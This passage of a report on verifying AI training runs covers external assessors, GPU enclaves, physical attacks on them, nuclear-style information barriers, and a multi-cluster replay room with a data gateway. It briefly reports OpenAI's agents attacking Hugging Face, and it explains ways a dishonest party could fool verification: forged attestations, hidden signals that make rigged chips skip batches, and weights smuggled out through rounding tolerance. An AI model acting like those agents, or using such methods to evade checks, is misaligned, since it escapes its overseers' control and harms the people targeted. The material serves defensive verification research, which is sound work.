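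All three teams may tell the public how redactions or missing access affected their conclusions. This resembles the chemical inspectors' duty to report how much cooperation they received. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report. That committee is part of OpenAI's structure, whereas two hostile states would need a body that neither controlled.

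Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even when employees do talk to Apollo, it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

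Time is another limit. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's office for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Replay inspectors would have an easier task, since comparing hashes and weights takes little judgment, but they would face the same problem if they had to search the training text.

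### Secrets that fit in an inspector's memory

Guards at the exit can find a disk or a sheet of paper, but they can't find a number that an inspector has memorized. Five hyperparameters with three digits each come to 15 digits, or about 50 bits, which is less to memorize than two phone numbers. The 16-bit weights of the trillion-weight model come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and an inspector who memorized 50 of them every minute would need about 600,000 years. If the searches work and no device transmits anything, physical rules can therefore protect weights and most of the training text very well, but they protect training methods only if inspectors never see them.

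Some memorized settings would be worth little because they suit only one model size or data mixture. A general trick would be worth more, and an inspector might need to remember only that it works. An earlier METR project at Anthropic suggests that developers take this risk seriously. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic still gave the researchers substitute codenames for unreleased models.

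METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the R&D speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

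The redactions didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So outsiders can reach an independent conclusion under strict confidentiality, though the public has to take much of the evidence on trust. The redactions kept the secrets only from METR's readers. METR's staff had seen the secrets, which Anthropic could tolerate because METR is a nonprofit evaluator and not a competing developer.

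A treaty inspector might later work for an AI developer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. Banning inspectors from working in the industry for several years after they leave would reduce the risk, but would also make it harder to hire people who understand training code. Secrecy agreements offer even less protection if the inspector reports to a rival government that wants the information, and a visit by such an inspector can easily look like spying.

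It is safer to keep secrets that are short enough to memorize off any screen inspectors can see. Anthropic already withholds its model architecture from METR, its most trusted evaluator. A replay machine can't run without the architecture, so a prover with the same policy would have to load code that no inspector may read. The verifier would need some assurance from the machine itself that it had run the committed code and reported the result accurately.

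## Replay inside GPU confidential-computing enclaves

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware closes off from everyone else using the machine, including its administrator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and can sign a statement identifying the software loaded in it. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the cloud company with their data. In a replay, the encryption would protect the prover's files, and the signed statement would assure the verifier that the agreed program ran.

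Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary software can run inside with few changes. NVIDIA's Hopper generation extended the protection to GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Companies mainly use these products to run finished models, so the replay described below would be a new use.

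### One replay from boot to key deletion

Suppose the verifier has challenged one segment of the hypothetical trillion-weight run. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the chips start up and shut down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how an enclave obtains the keys to a secret model. Combined with Shavit's procedure, the steps would be:

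1. The machine boots. Each chip checks that its maker has signed the firmware. As the virtual machine loads, the processor records a hash of its software, called a *measurement*. The GPU locks its debugging port and turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing.
2. The processor and the GPU agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt the data that passes between them.
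3. Both chips sign reports of their measurements and firmware versions. This is *attestation*. Each report includes a random number that the recipient has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The prover and the verifier compare the measurements with those of the program they approved.
4. The enclave sends its attestation to the prover's key server, along with a public key that it has just generated. If the attestation is correct, the server encrypts the decryption key for the files so that only this enclave can read it.
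5. The enclave loads the encrypted checkpoint, batches, settings and code, decrypts them, and checks their hashes against the commitments.
6. It re-executes the segment and compares the result with the committed weights.
7. It signs a verdict that contains the commitments, the program's measurement and the word "pass" or "fail".
8. The virtual machine shuts down and the chips destroy their keys, which is one way to erase the files.

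The prover must wait for the attestation before releasing its key, or its files could end up on an unprotected machine. The measurement must also cover everything that affects the program's behavior. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) suggests that gaps in this coverage may be the most likely way for enclaves to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits found such gaps in WhatsApp's enclave system, where settings outside the measurement could change what the software did. In a replay, an unmeasured setting might turn on a debugging log that writes training text to an ordinary disk.

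### Who has to read the code

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is safe. Software that copied every batch to an outside server would still produce a valid attestation. Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code. Each party should also be able to compile the code and get exactly the same file, because otherwise whoever compiles it could add unaudited code. For a replay, the prover would check the code for leaks, and the verifier would check it for ways to produce a false pass.

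In their design, the enclave program is a generic loader that contains no secrets, since anyone who has the program can reverse-engineer it. The model's architecture and weights arrive later as encrypted data. This works for running a finished model, but in training, much of what the prover wants to hide is code, such as custom kernels and the data pipeline. If the prover puts that code in the shared program, the verifier's experts will learn the prover's training methods.

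The prover could instead send its training code in encrypted form. A public program would run it in a *sandbox*, a compartment with no access to the network or the rest of the enclave. The public program would withhold the final checkpoint until the replay was over, so the hidden code couldn't copy it. The code also couldn't contain the weights, because a few megabytes can't hold 2 TB. But one megabyte can hold more than 100 documents of the length assumed earlier. The prover could hide forbidden text in the code and train on it without declaring it, and the replay would still match.

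Somebody therefore has to read the hidden code. The two sides could appoint a reviewer they both accept, but that person could memorize the methods just as an inspector could. Gloria Z leaves open whether a program can be checked properly while the developer keeps parts of it secret.

### How much of a model fits in one enclave

An enclave's protection extends only as far as the group of chips that can attest together. On NVIDIA's systems, the largest such group stayed at eight GPUs from Hopper to Blackwell and grew to 72 with Vera Rubin:

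| | Hopper | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by NVIDIA's own processor |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted, with faster hardware encryption on some systems | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Closed to outside access, but not encrypted | Closed to outside access | Closed to outside access |
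| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Most GPUs in one attested group | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Total GPU memory | 1.1 TB (H200) | 2.3 TB (B300) | About 21 TB |

GPU memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the GPU, but the cables and circuit boards between GPUs are easier to reach. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a reply confirmed that a physical attack could expose data on Hopper's unencrypted links, though suitable measuring equipment might be hard to get.

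The full training state of the trillion-weight model takes 14 TB. An eight-GPU B300 server could hold about a sixth of that, so the replay would need at least seven servers. Traffic between the servers would leave the hardware's protection, so the software would have to encrypt it. A single server could instead keep most of the state encrypted on disk and load it piece by piece, but this would be slow.

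A Vera Rubin rack could hold the whole state and leave about 7 TB for gradients and intermediate results. NVIDIA announced the rack in January 2026, and VentureBeat describes it as the first to extend confidential computing across a full rack of processors, GPUs and the links between them. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, reports that older Grace Blackwell racks gained a similar mode in October 2026. Customers who use that mode must build and secure the entire operating system themselves, which would give the two sides more code to review.

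Computing speed is also a constraint. By NVIDIA's specifications, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can perform at most about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16-bit precision. The example segment of 100 steps needs about 10²² operations, so it would take about a day if the rack achieved 40% of its maximum speed. A 95% chance of catching a prover that had fabricated 5% of its run requires replaying 60 segments, which would take about two months.

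### What the protection costs

Confidential computing adds little delay when a model fits on one GPU. In 2024, researchers at Phala, a company that sells enclave computing, ran language models of 8 to 70 billion weights on a Hopper GPU with and without the protection. It slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and the slowdown almost disappeared for the largest model. The delay comes mainly from exchanging data between the GPU and the CPU, and a large model spends more of its time computing.

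NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a test on a B300 server, using a model with 397 billion weights. The headline figure is 98% of normal speed, but the detailed results show losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on request length and how many requests arrived at once. The comparison run left out an optional setting that can speed up communication between GPUs, so the loss compared with a fully tuned system might be larger.

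Neither test involved training, in which GPUs must combine their gradients at every step. Lee, Wang and colleagues measured training in 2025 with four GPU enclaves that encrypted all traffic between them. A training step took about eight times as long as without enclaves on average, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Blackwell's built-in encryption of GPU links is meant to avoid most of this slowdown, but it does not cover the network between servers.

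A verifier could perhaps tolerate even an eightfold slowdown, because it replays only part of the run. In the example, sixty segments make up 6% of the original training. Replaying them eight times slower would take 48% as much chip time as the whole run. That would be a lot for a routine inspection, but might be acceptable for a treaty that covers only a few models.

Running a model in an enclave without GPUs costs far more. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on a model inside an enclave so that the model's owner and the auditor could hide their files from each other. They used Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves with four processor cores to run Llama 3.1, which had eight billion weights compressed to 4 bits each. The model answered 500 prompts for each of three tests.

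| Set-up | Words or pieces of words per second | Cost per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper reports that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure matches the prices in the table, but the second compares ordinary processors with the GPU. The enclave actually cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It roughly doubled the price because it required renting a larger machine, and most of the remaining difference came from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

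The system's attestation also ties one overall score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. A replay machine could use the same method to test the final checkpoint without showing the tests to the prover.

### Replaying a few layers at a time

A verifier can also use a small enclave to check a large model one piece at a time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they never see. The customer supplies the data and settings and wants proof that the company did the work.

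A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. AFTUNE divides the training run into *blocks*, each covering a few neighboring layers over a few steps, such as layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24. During training, the company stores and hashes the values that cross the edges of each block:

- the numbers that pass forward from one group of layers to the next
- the gradients that pass back in the other direction
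- the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of the block's steps

After training, the customer picks blocks at random. The enclave loads the stored values for one block and checks their hashes. It then computes the layers forwards and backwards, updates the weights, and compares the results with the stored ones, allowing for small rounding differences. It needs nothing from the rest of the model. Neighboring blocks share an edge, so a company that falsified one edge would have to make it fit the blocks on both sides. The chain starts from the customer's own data and the published hash of the original model, which the company can't change later.

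Jin and colleagues ran the checks in a 16 GB Intel enclave without a GPU. Recording the values made training 11% to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights and 18% to 36% slower for one with eight billion. The slowdown was smaller with larger blocks because they have fewer edges. These tests used a simple optimizer that keeps little extra state. With the AdamW optimizer, the slowdown for the smaller model rose from 21% to 33% at the same block size. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes with the simpler optimizer.

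Jin and colleagues calculated the detection rates from the odds that a random check hits a false block, much as for randomly chosen segments. A company that skipped a quarter of the steps would leave many false blocks, and checking 5% of all blocks would expose it 87% of the time. Small changes are much harder to catch. If the company altered 10% of the weights in a single step, the customer would have only a 50% chance of noticing, even after checking half of all blocks.

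An attacker could try to hide a change within the rounding tolerance, so Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to the weights that would plant a hidden behavior or force a wrong answer. These changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, so the enclave would detect them if it checked the affected block.

AFTUNE has an easier privacy problem than a treaty inspection because its customer already knows the data and settings, neither of which a treaty verifier should learn. AFTUNE would also produce enormous records for the trillion-weight example. If the model is 20,000 numbers wide and has 100 layers in groups of four, each step of 16 million tokens would produce about 33 TB of values at the edges of the groups, or more than three million TB over the whole run. The prover could store just the hashes and recreate the values for challenged blocks, but only if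 it could repeat its training bit for bit. The values would also need careful protection because they include the kind of gradients attackers have used to reconstruct text.

One layer of that model would have a training state of about 140 GB, far too much for a 16 GB enclave. An eight-GPU B300 server could hold ten layers and still have 900 GB left for intermediate results. The verifier could therefore combine AFTUNE's blocks with GPU enclaves and avoid needing a full rack, although nobody has measured how well this would work in training at that size.

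### Physical attacks on enclaves

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeated memory encryption on Intel and AMD machines. Memory encryption is supposed to protect data even from someone who can open the server. All three attacks required physical access and equipment that a hobbyist could afford.

| Attack | Researchers | Budget | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
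| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | About $50 | The secrecy of Intel SGX memory, and AMD SEV-SNP's attestation |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Under $1,000 | The secrecy of an Intel SGX attestation key, which allowed forged attestations |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | The secrecy of keys on newer Intel and AMD servers, including those with TDX and SEV-SNP |

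TEE.fail matters most for replay because it worked on the kind of server that hosts NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. A GPU enclave depends on attestations from both the GPU and the processor. The researchers stole the processor's key and could use it to make an unprotected AI job look protected, without breaking the GPU itself.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent such physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA said that physical security around the machines reduces the risk. NVIDIA's white paper, from two months before TEE.fail, lists protection against devices that eavesdrop on memory connections as a goal but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the processor's memory, but neither company promises protection against such devices.

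A locked room and a camera would do little in a treaty inspection if the building's owner were the attacker, though they might deter a dishonest technician in a commercial data center. A prover who kept the machine could use a stolen attestation key to sign a false passing result, and a verifier who kept it could read the weights from memory. With a stolen attestation key, the verifier could also attack remotely by presenting a fake enclave to the prover's key server and receiving the key that decrypts the files.

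RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends enclaves for models that the most capable states might try to steal, provided the enclaves resist physical attack. The 2025 results suggest that enclaves on ordinary servers don't yet do so. The two sides would therefore have to guard the machine together for as long as it held secrets. They would also have to guard it before the secrets were loaded, because a key stolen then would still work later.

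### Who holds the root key

A chip's attestation is believable only because the chip's maker has certified its key. Anyone who controls the maker's own signing key, called the *root key*, can certify a fake chip and, without touching the machine, produce a valid attestation for any program.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of Intel's shares. A few weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which NVIDIA denied having. A Chinese prover would have reason to fear that the US government could order a maker to certify a fake enclave, and a Chinese verifier might suspect that an American developer could obtain a forged pass. Neither could rule this out by examining the chips, since outsiders can't see the full designs or follow each chip through the factory.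 Vera Rubin racks would concentrate trust in a single company, because NVIDIA makes both the processor and the GPU.

Gloria Z regards this lack of auditability as the biggest problem with enclaves. Publicly documented security chips, such as those from the OpenTitan project, show that makers can disclose part of the design. But an inspector would still need to confirm that the factory built the published design and that nobody copied the keys.

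The argument for enclaves is strongest where both sides are willing to rely on the chip maker. If a national regulator inspected a domestic company, the company or the chip maker would probably have to commit a crime to forge a verdict, and courts could punish that crime. The equipment is already on sale, and customers other than regulators pay for its development. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use enclaves to keep users' AI requests private, so they have commercial reasons to fix faults and let outsiders examine their software. A regulator could build on that work without asking companies to install special machines.

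The alternatives without enclaves give up some of this privacy. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed a replay check that adds 14.3% to the computation needed for training and works on different kinds of GPU. They call hardware attestation an incomplete basis for trust. But their check relies on a committee that replays parts of the training and needs access to the data, and it doesn't keep that data private during a dispute. A developer worried about industrial espionage might reasonably prefer an imperfect enclave to such a committee.

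Commercial demand may not produce chips secure enough for treaty use. Cloud customers want protection from a careless or dishonest operator, and few would pay much more for chips that could withstand a government with months of access to the building. Gloria Z thinks the known faults can be fixed with enough work, but sees no settled answer on who should create and certify the keys.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the same test can run on several kinds of enclave, so that each party can rely on the result it trusts. If the verifier required a pass on enclaves from two makers in different countries, a prover would have to forge two attestations to cheat. But the prover would have to load its weights into both machines, and a weakness in either could expose them. Different chips also round differently, so the verifier would have to accept results within a tolerance. A prover that trusts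 neither maker would need protection that does not depend on the chips, such as a sealed room that both sides control.

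## Replay rooms and tamper-evident equipment for parties that distrust each other's hardware

Researchers in nuclear arms control have long worked on a smaller version of this problem, in which an inspector wants to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. A detector can confirm this by measuring the warhead's gamma rays, but the measurement also reveals how the host built the weapon. The host will allow it only if the device hides the measurement and displays an agreed answer, such as "valid" or "invalid". The inspector has to trust that answer without seeing the data. Researchers call such a device an *information barrier*. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues date the idea to the 1980s and the name to the late 1990s. A replay room would similarly hide the weights and training text from inspectors while giving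 them an agreed answer.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes certification from authentication. Certification assures the host that a device is safe to use near a warhead and neither stores nor transmits secrets. Authentication assures the inspector that the device works properly and that nobody has tampered with it. The two checks conflict because a host that takes a device apart to certify it also has an ideal opportunity to tamper with it.

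Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own radiation detectors had to send copies to the host country 30 days before a visit. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling the equipment while an inspector watched, and it stored the equipment between visits. Inspectors could accept this because the detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to show that an object was not nuclear, and could be tested with a radioactive sample. A machine that repeats AI training is far more complicated, and no quick test would reveal whether someone had altered it to give false results.

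### What TRIS and CIVET showed the inspector

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. TRIS records the radiation pattern of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, stores it as a template, and later checks whether other warheads match it. An earlier version ran on a laptop, which inspectors can't easily examine. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, rank protecting the warhead's design above convincing the inspector, so the host supplies the device.

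TRIS contains two small computers in a welded steel case. The "red" computer reads the detector and handles the secret data, while the "black" one runs a keypad and a four-line display. A steel plate about a centimeter thick separates them, and they communicate by flashes of light through pinholes. Once the measurements begin, they exchange only numbered codes, and each code calls up a fixed message on the display, so the inspector never sees a reading. To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and each computer hashes that number together with its programs. The hashes must match those from an identical machine known to be sound.

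Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a different system called CIVET, described in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988). The paper starts from an impossible arrangement in which an impartial inspector would look at everything, report only whether there was contraband, and then have the memory of the visit erased. CIVET replaced this inspector with a cheap, nearly obsolete PC that had no hard disk or other permanent memory and whose floppy drives could only read. Every measurement took the same time, so the duration revealed nothing, and the screen displayed only what both sides had agreed to disclose.

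The host country would hold the equipment before the inspection and could take it apart to look for hidden transmitters. Afterwards the inspectors would take it home under both countries' seals and look for signs that the host had tampered with it. They would also keep the program disks and compare them with their own copies. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that the US Departments of Energy and Defense used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in exercises and demonstrations.

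This rotation would be hard to copy for replay. A host could let CIVET leave the country because its memory emptied when it was switched off. An AI server contains many small chips that keep data without power, so a prover would be unlikely to let a rival take home a machine that had held its weights. If the verifier can't examine its machine afterwards, it has to rely on checks before and during the replay.

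### Why no complex device has satisfied both sides

Even TRIS had gaps. Weber, Strother and colleagues point out in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the part that turned detector signals into data sat outside the protected case. A programmable chip inside the case also held data that the software check did not cover. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on an information barrier from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into regular use. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, also at Sandia, still describe building a barrier that inspectors can authenticate as the central problem in warhead verification.

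Three decades of work have produced no electronics that rival states could both trust, except extremely simple custom chips, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper published in June 2026. Tests can show that a device gives the right answer on the cases tested, but they can't prove that it contains no hidden function. In one demonstration, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that control how its silicon conducts. The circuitry and layout stayed the same, so the change would be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. For software, no general procedure can decide whether any given program is secure, so any inspection with a deadline will miss some flaws.

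Vavrek and colleagues showed how a host could exploit a device that seems clean. They connected a gamma-ray detector to a small computer and imagined a host that knew the hour of the inspection. During that hour, hidden code would randomly duplicate 10% of the detected gamma rays. The host could then remove 10% of the nuclear material from the warhead without changing the result. The code replaced functions in a common mathematical library, so a hash of the measurement program itself would still match.

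Their countermeasure is to run the device through a secret sequence of random settings before the host receives it, and again after the host returns it. The settings include unusual detector voltages and false dates. If the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance allows, the device has been altered. The test exposed both kinds of tampering that the researchers tried. A verifier could test a replay machine in the same way, using small training jobs whose results it already knew. But the test works only if the random settings trigger the hidden function, so it would probably miss code that reacts only to one particular checkpoint.

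Some nuclear researchers avoid the problem by doing without electronics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a proposal by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues in which a physical process scrambles the measurement like a hash, so nobody has to trust a computer to hide the data. Replaying a training run requires computers, but simple physical parts can control what goes in and out of them.

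### Seals, weld patterns and dismantled machines

After the two sides have examined a device, they need to know that nobody has opened or replaced it since. A *seal* should break or change visibly if someone tries to get in, though it doesn't keep them out. Defeating a seal means opening and restoring it, or replacing it with a copy, without the inspector noticing. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of commercial and government seals and found quick ways to defeat them with simple tools. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with a state's resources could defeat most seals, locks and passwords.

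A pattern is harder to forge if even its maker couldn't repeat it. The metal in TRIS's welds forms crystals at random as it cools, so no two cases are alike. An inspector spends about ten minutes scanning the welds with a device that induces small electric currents in the steel, then compares the result with an earlier scan. The scan also reveals holes that somebody has drilled and filled. Circuit boards inside the ends of the case carry a continuous spiral of wire a quarter of a millimeter wide, which a drill would cut. Some chips have a similar fingerprint, because tiny manufacturing differences affect how they respond to electrical signals. Cankaya considers such features useful extra protection but expects guards and cameras to remain necessary, since neither side knows everything the other can do.

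None of this helps if the device was already rigged when the parties first sealed it. For that, they can buy many identical devices and take some of them apart. X-rays can reveal an extra chip or wire without damaging the device, while destructive inspection, such as grinding a chip down layer by layer, reveals more but leaves nothing to use. The formula for randomly chosen segments applies here too. With a share p of flawed devices and n examined at random, the chance of finding at least one is

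1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the devices are flawed and the examination always detects a flaw, examining 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed device. If the examination detects only one flaw in ten, the chance falls to about 26%.

The parties could hold a simpler lottery for a single room. The supplier delivers ten identical machines, and the other side picks one at random for the room and dismantles the rest. A supplier that had rigged one of the ten would have a 10% chance of getting it into the room and a 90% chance of exposure, again assuming that the examiners recognize the change. This is affordable for a device the size of TRIS, but a rack of AI chips costs millions of dollars, and flaws are hardest to find in its most complex chips. Random dismantling therefore makes sense for simple parts, but the parties need another way to guard against tampering in complex ones.

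### Cankaya's room with three clusters

Cankaya designs a replay room around this division, in which each side trusts its own computers and both sides inspect only simple optical parts that contain no processor. The room would stand inside the prover's data center, so even encrypted secrets would not have to leave the building. It would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would have its own air gap, and the clusters' hardware and software would need to come from separate sources.

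The replay begins when the verifier sends in the hashes of its chosen segment over an optical fiber. The prover fears that the verifier's cluster could send secrets back out along the same fiber, so the link carries light in only one direction, with only a laser at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. The prover also watches the fiber for any light traveling backwards.

The prover then supplies the checkpoint, batches, settings and code. A *splitter* copies this stream to all three clusters. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibers fused side by side so that light passes from one into the other. Inspectors can examine the joint with a microscope, or destroy a splitter to be sure, since the prover can quickly replace it. Because every cluster receives the same light, the prover can't give genuine files to one and altered files to another.

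Each cluster first checks the files against the commitments and then re-executes the segment. Re-execution needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust completely, even when it bought them itself. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into an *instructor* and an *executor*. The instructor is a small computer simple enough for its owner to check thoroughly, and the executor is a set of ordinary AI accelerators. The instructor gives the executor the inputs for the segment but not the final weights that the prover committed to, so a rigged accelerator can't simply copy the expected answer. The executor returns its own result, and the instructor compares it with the committed weights.

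The prover could still cheat with the answer withheld, because it chooses the inputs. It could hide a signal in the last digits of the starting weights that makes a rigged accelerator skip certain batches. If the prover had secretly skipped the same batches in the original run, the replay would match the false record. To protect against this, the verifier's cluster includes accelerators the prover had no chance to rig. A Chinese verifier might use Huawei chips, for example, but would then have to reproduce the rounding of an American prover's NVIDIA chips exactly.

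The clusters compare their results before anything leaves the room. If they agree, the room releases a short message, such as the challenged hashes and a sign that no problem was found. The verifier's cluster has just read the prover's weights and could hide information about them in this message, so a splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover can check every bit against its own cluster's output. If the clusters disagree, no message leaves the room and the parties investigate.

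Even a message with the right bits could carry secrets in its exact timing or in slight variations of the light. The prover's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and resends it with its own laser, after a random delay or in a batch with other messages, so that only the bits are passed on. The prover could change a "fail" to a "pass" at this point, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's cluster, which checks that it still matches the original.

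The need for agreement gives each side a veto. A prover that knew it would fail could program its own cluster to report a pass, and the verifier would get a dispute instead of a "fail". The third cluster would then show which side's result differs from the other two. But the prover would have gained time, and it could blame a technical fault. Cankaya leaves the form of the investigation to negotiators, since it is partly a political question.

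Parts of the design resemble systems that engineers have already tested. In TrustGuard, a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results match. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the sentry from about 3,500 lines of hardware code. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft also use several computers that check one another, mainly to survive breakdowns rather than to catch an attacker. The complete replay room was still only a design in June 2026, when Cankaya published the paper, partly so that experts could look for mistakes in it.

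### A neutral data center, a gateway and new chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting the trusted equipment in a "mutually verified data center" that both sides check and that can run computations on secret data. Simpler verification devices in ordinary data centers would supply the evidence. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as treaties that cover secret military uses of AI. It rates rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

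A neutral site can be better guarded than a room in every data center, and it leaves fewer places where a leak could occur. But the prover has to send its files out of its own building, and both sides have to accept the same facility. Cankaya thinks processors that two rival states both trust are so hard to achieve that researchers should largely stop pursuing them. The two approaches could be combined by putting separate clusters and optical splitters at a neutral site, but the parties would then also need a secure way to bring the files there.

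The Secure Gateway Device is used earlier, when the prover makes its commitments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes installing it on every line between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that passes through and gives the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the data and has to produce it for replay when challenged. This would make it hard for the prover to commit to the record of one run while its chips delivered the results of another.

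Network traffic can carry hidden messages because computers can freely choose some of the numbers in each packet's header. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers. If one side alone generated the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so both sides contribute. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule. As in the replay room, splitters let both sides check that the equipment is working correctly.

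Cankaya and colleagues have so far run the gateway only as a Python simulation, at about 39 million bits per second. A typical data center line carries 100 billion bits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers at that speed, and Cankaya's team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

The gateway would also leave one large gap unless replay became exact. If inspectors have to tolerate small rounding differences in a model's answers, a dishonest prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token it sends to customers. With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that comes to 40 million bits per second, enough for the prover to smuggle out a 1 TB model from a forbidden training run in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues see exact replay as the main remedy.

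In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others published a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or *flexHEG*, which would move the check into the AI chips. Every AI accelerator would have a second processor with an openly auditable design, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The second processor would observe the accelerator and enforce agreed rules. It could, for example, record hashes of the weights during training, as Shavit proposed to do with firmware. The prover would not need to bring all its secrets to a separate machine for this. But both sides would have to trust the same processor, and they have not managed that with much simpler devices. The chips would also take years to design and install. Cankaya wants a system that parties can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored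 hardware.

| Design | What both sides have to trust | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's replay room | Optical parts, walls and guards | Written design |
| Mutually verified data center | One facility that both sides have checked | Written design |
| Secure Gateway Device | Optical parts and the data center's physical security | Software simulation |
| flexHEG | A second processor and its enclosure on every AI chip | Written proposal |

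### Shared flaws, false alarms and the size of training runs

Three clusters add little security if one flaw affects them all. A few factories, mostly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so three fully separate supply chains may not exist. Cankaya answers that the small instructors matter most and can come from different makers and run different software. An attacker would have to defeat all the layers at once. Cankaya concedes that a state could build a copy of the room and practice in secret until an attack worked reliably.

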